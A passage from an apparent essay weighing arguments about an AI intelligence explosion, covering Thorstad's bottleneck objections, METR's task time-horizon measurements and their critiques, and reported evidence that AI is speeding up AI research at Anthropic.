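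Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In 2017 Yudkowsky answered a similar argument from Chollet by pointing out that people find ways round bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing. He also guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but had ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast, which would still be a great deal. The economic example is weaker than MIRI makes it look, because the world economy usually grows by only a few per cent a year. It is evidence that growth can continue despite bottlenecks, but not that it can become explosive.

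Chalmers had argued the opposite, that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He noted that the difference between Turing and an average person is small, but only Turing designed a computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when much was left to discover, and that many people as intelligent as Turing never designed a computer. He seems right that the example can't support a claim about many generations of machines.

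Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. This depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the Elo system that chess uses, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites critics of his measures to supply one that grows exponentially, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published such a measure less than a year after his paper appeared.

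### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on a range of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success at a task from the time an expert needs, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's 50% time horizon is the expert time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish in ten minutes.

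Wijk and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months. It also reports that in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

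The trend has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. She took this back in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She warned that this estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

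One reanalysis suggests that the estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

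However, equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon is therefore a doubtful unit for "ability" in a growth model, where each doubling is supposed to be the same kind of step.

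The other doubt is about tasks that no program can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate next also requires judgement that no program can mark, so it could become the tenth of research that doesn't speed up.

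Naam (2026) objects that benchmarks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation has the best models of September 2026 succeeding 80% of the time at tasks 26.7 hours long. OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller. The true gap may be narrower, because the 26.7 hours is estimated from scores on other benchmarks and METR did not measure it. But only a very large error would remove the gap, and a forecast about AI research should give more weight to real research than to test tasks.

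### Is the loop already running?

The shorter doubling time doesn't prove that f is below 2, because AI companies have also spent far more on chips and staff each year, which would have sped up progress somewhat even if AI had done none of the research. An explosion depends on whether AI's own contribution would make progress accelerate with a fixed amount of computing power.

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that a METR study in early November found that AI might be about doubling the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders can't check this because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret much of it.

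Davidson takes the doubling seriously, but it changes his view of some links in his loop more than others. He now thinks that more capable AI adds much more research work than he had believed. He also thinks that a twofold speed-up without much more computing power refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which implied that extra researchers would make little difference. But a bottleneck could still appear later, as in the model where progress accelerates for three doublings and then slows. He only slightly raises his estimate of the last link, from research effort to better AI.

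Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. He thinks it "still could go either way". Even if progress never accelerates on its own, he expects full automation to make it two or three times as fast, and doubts that society could cope with that pace.
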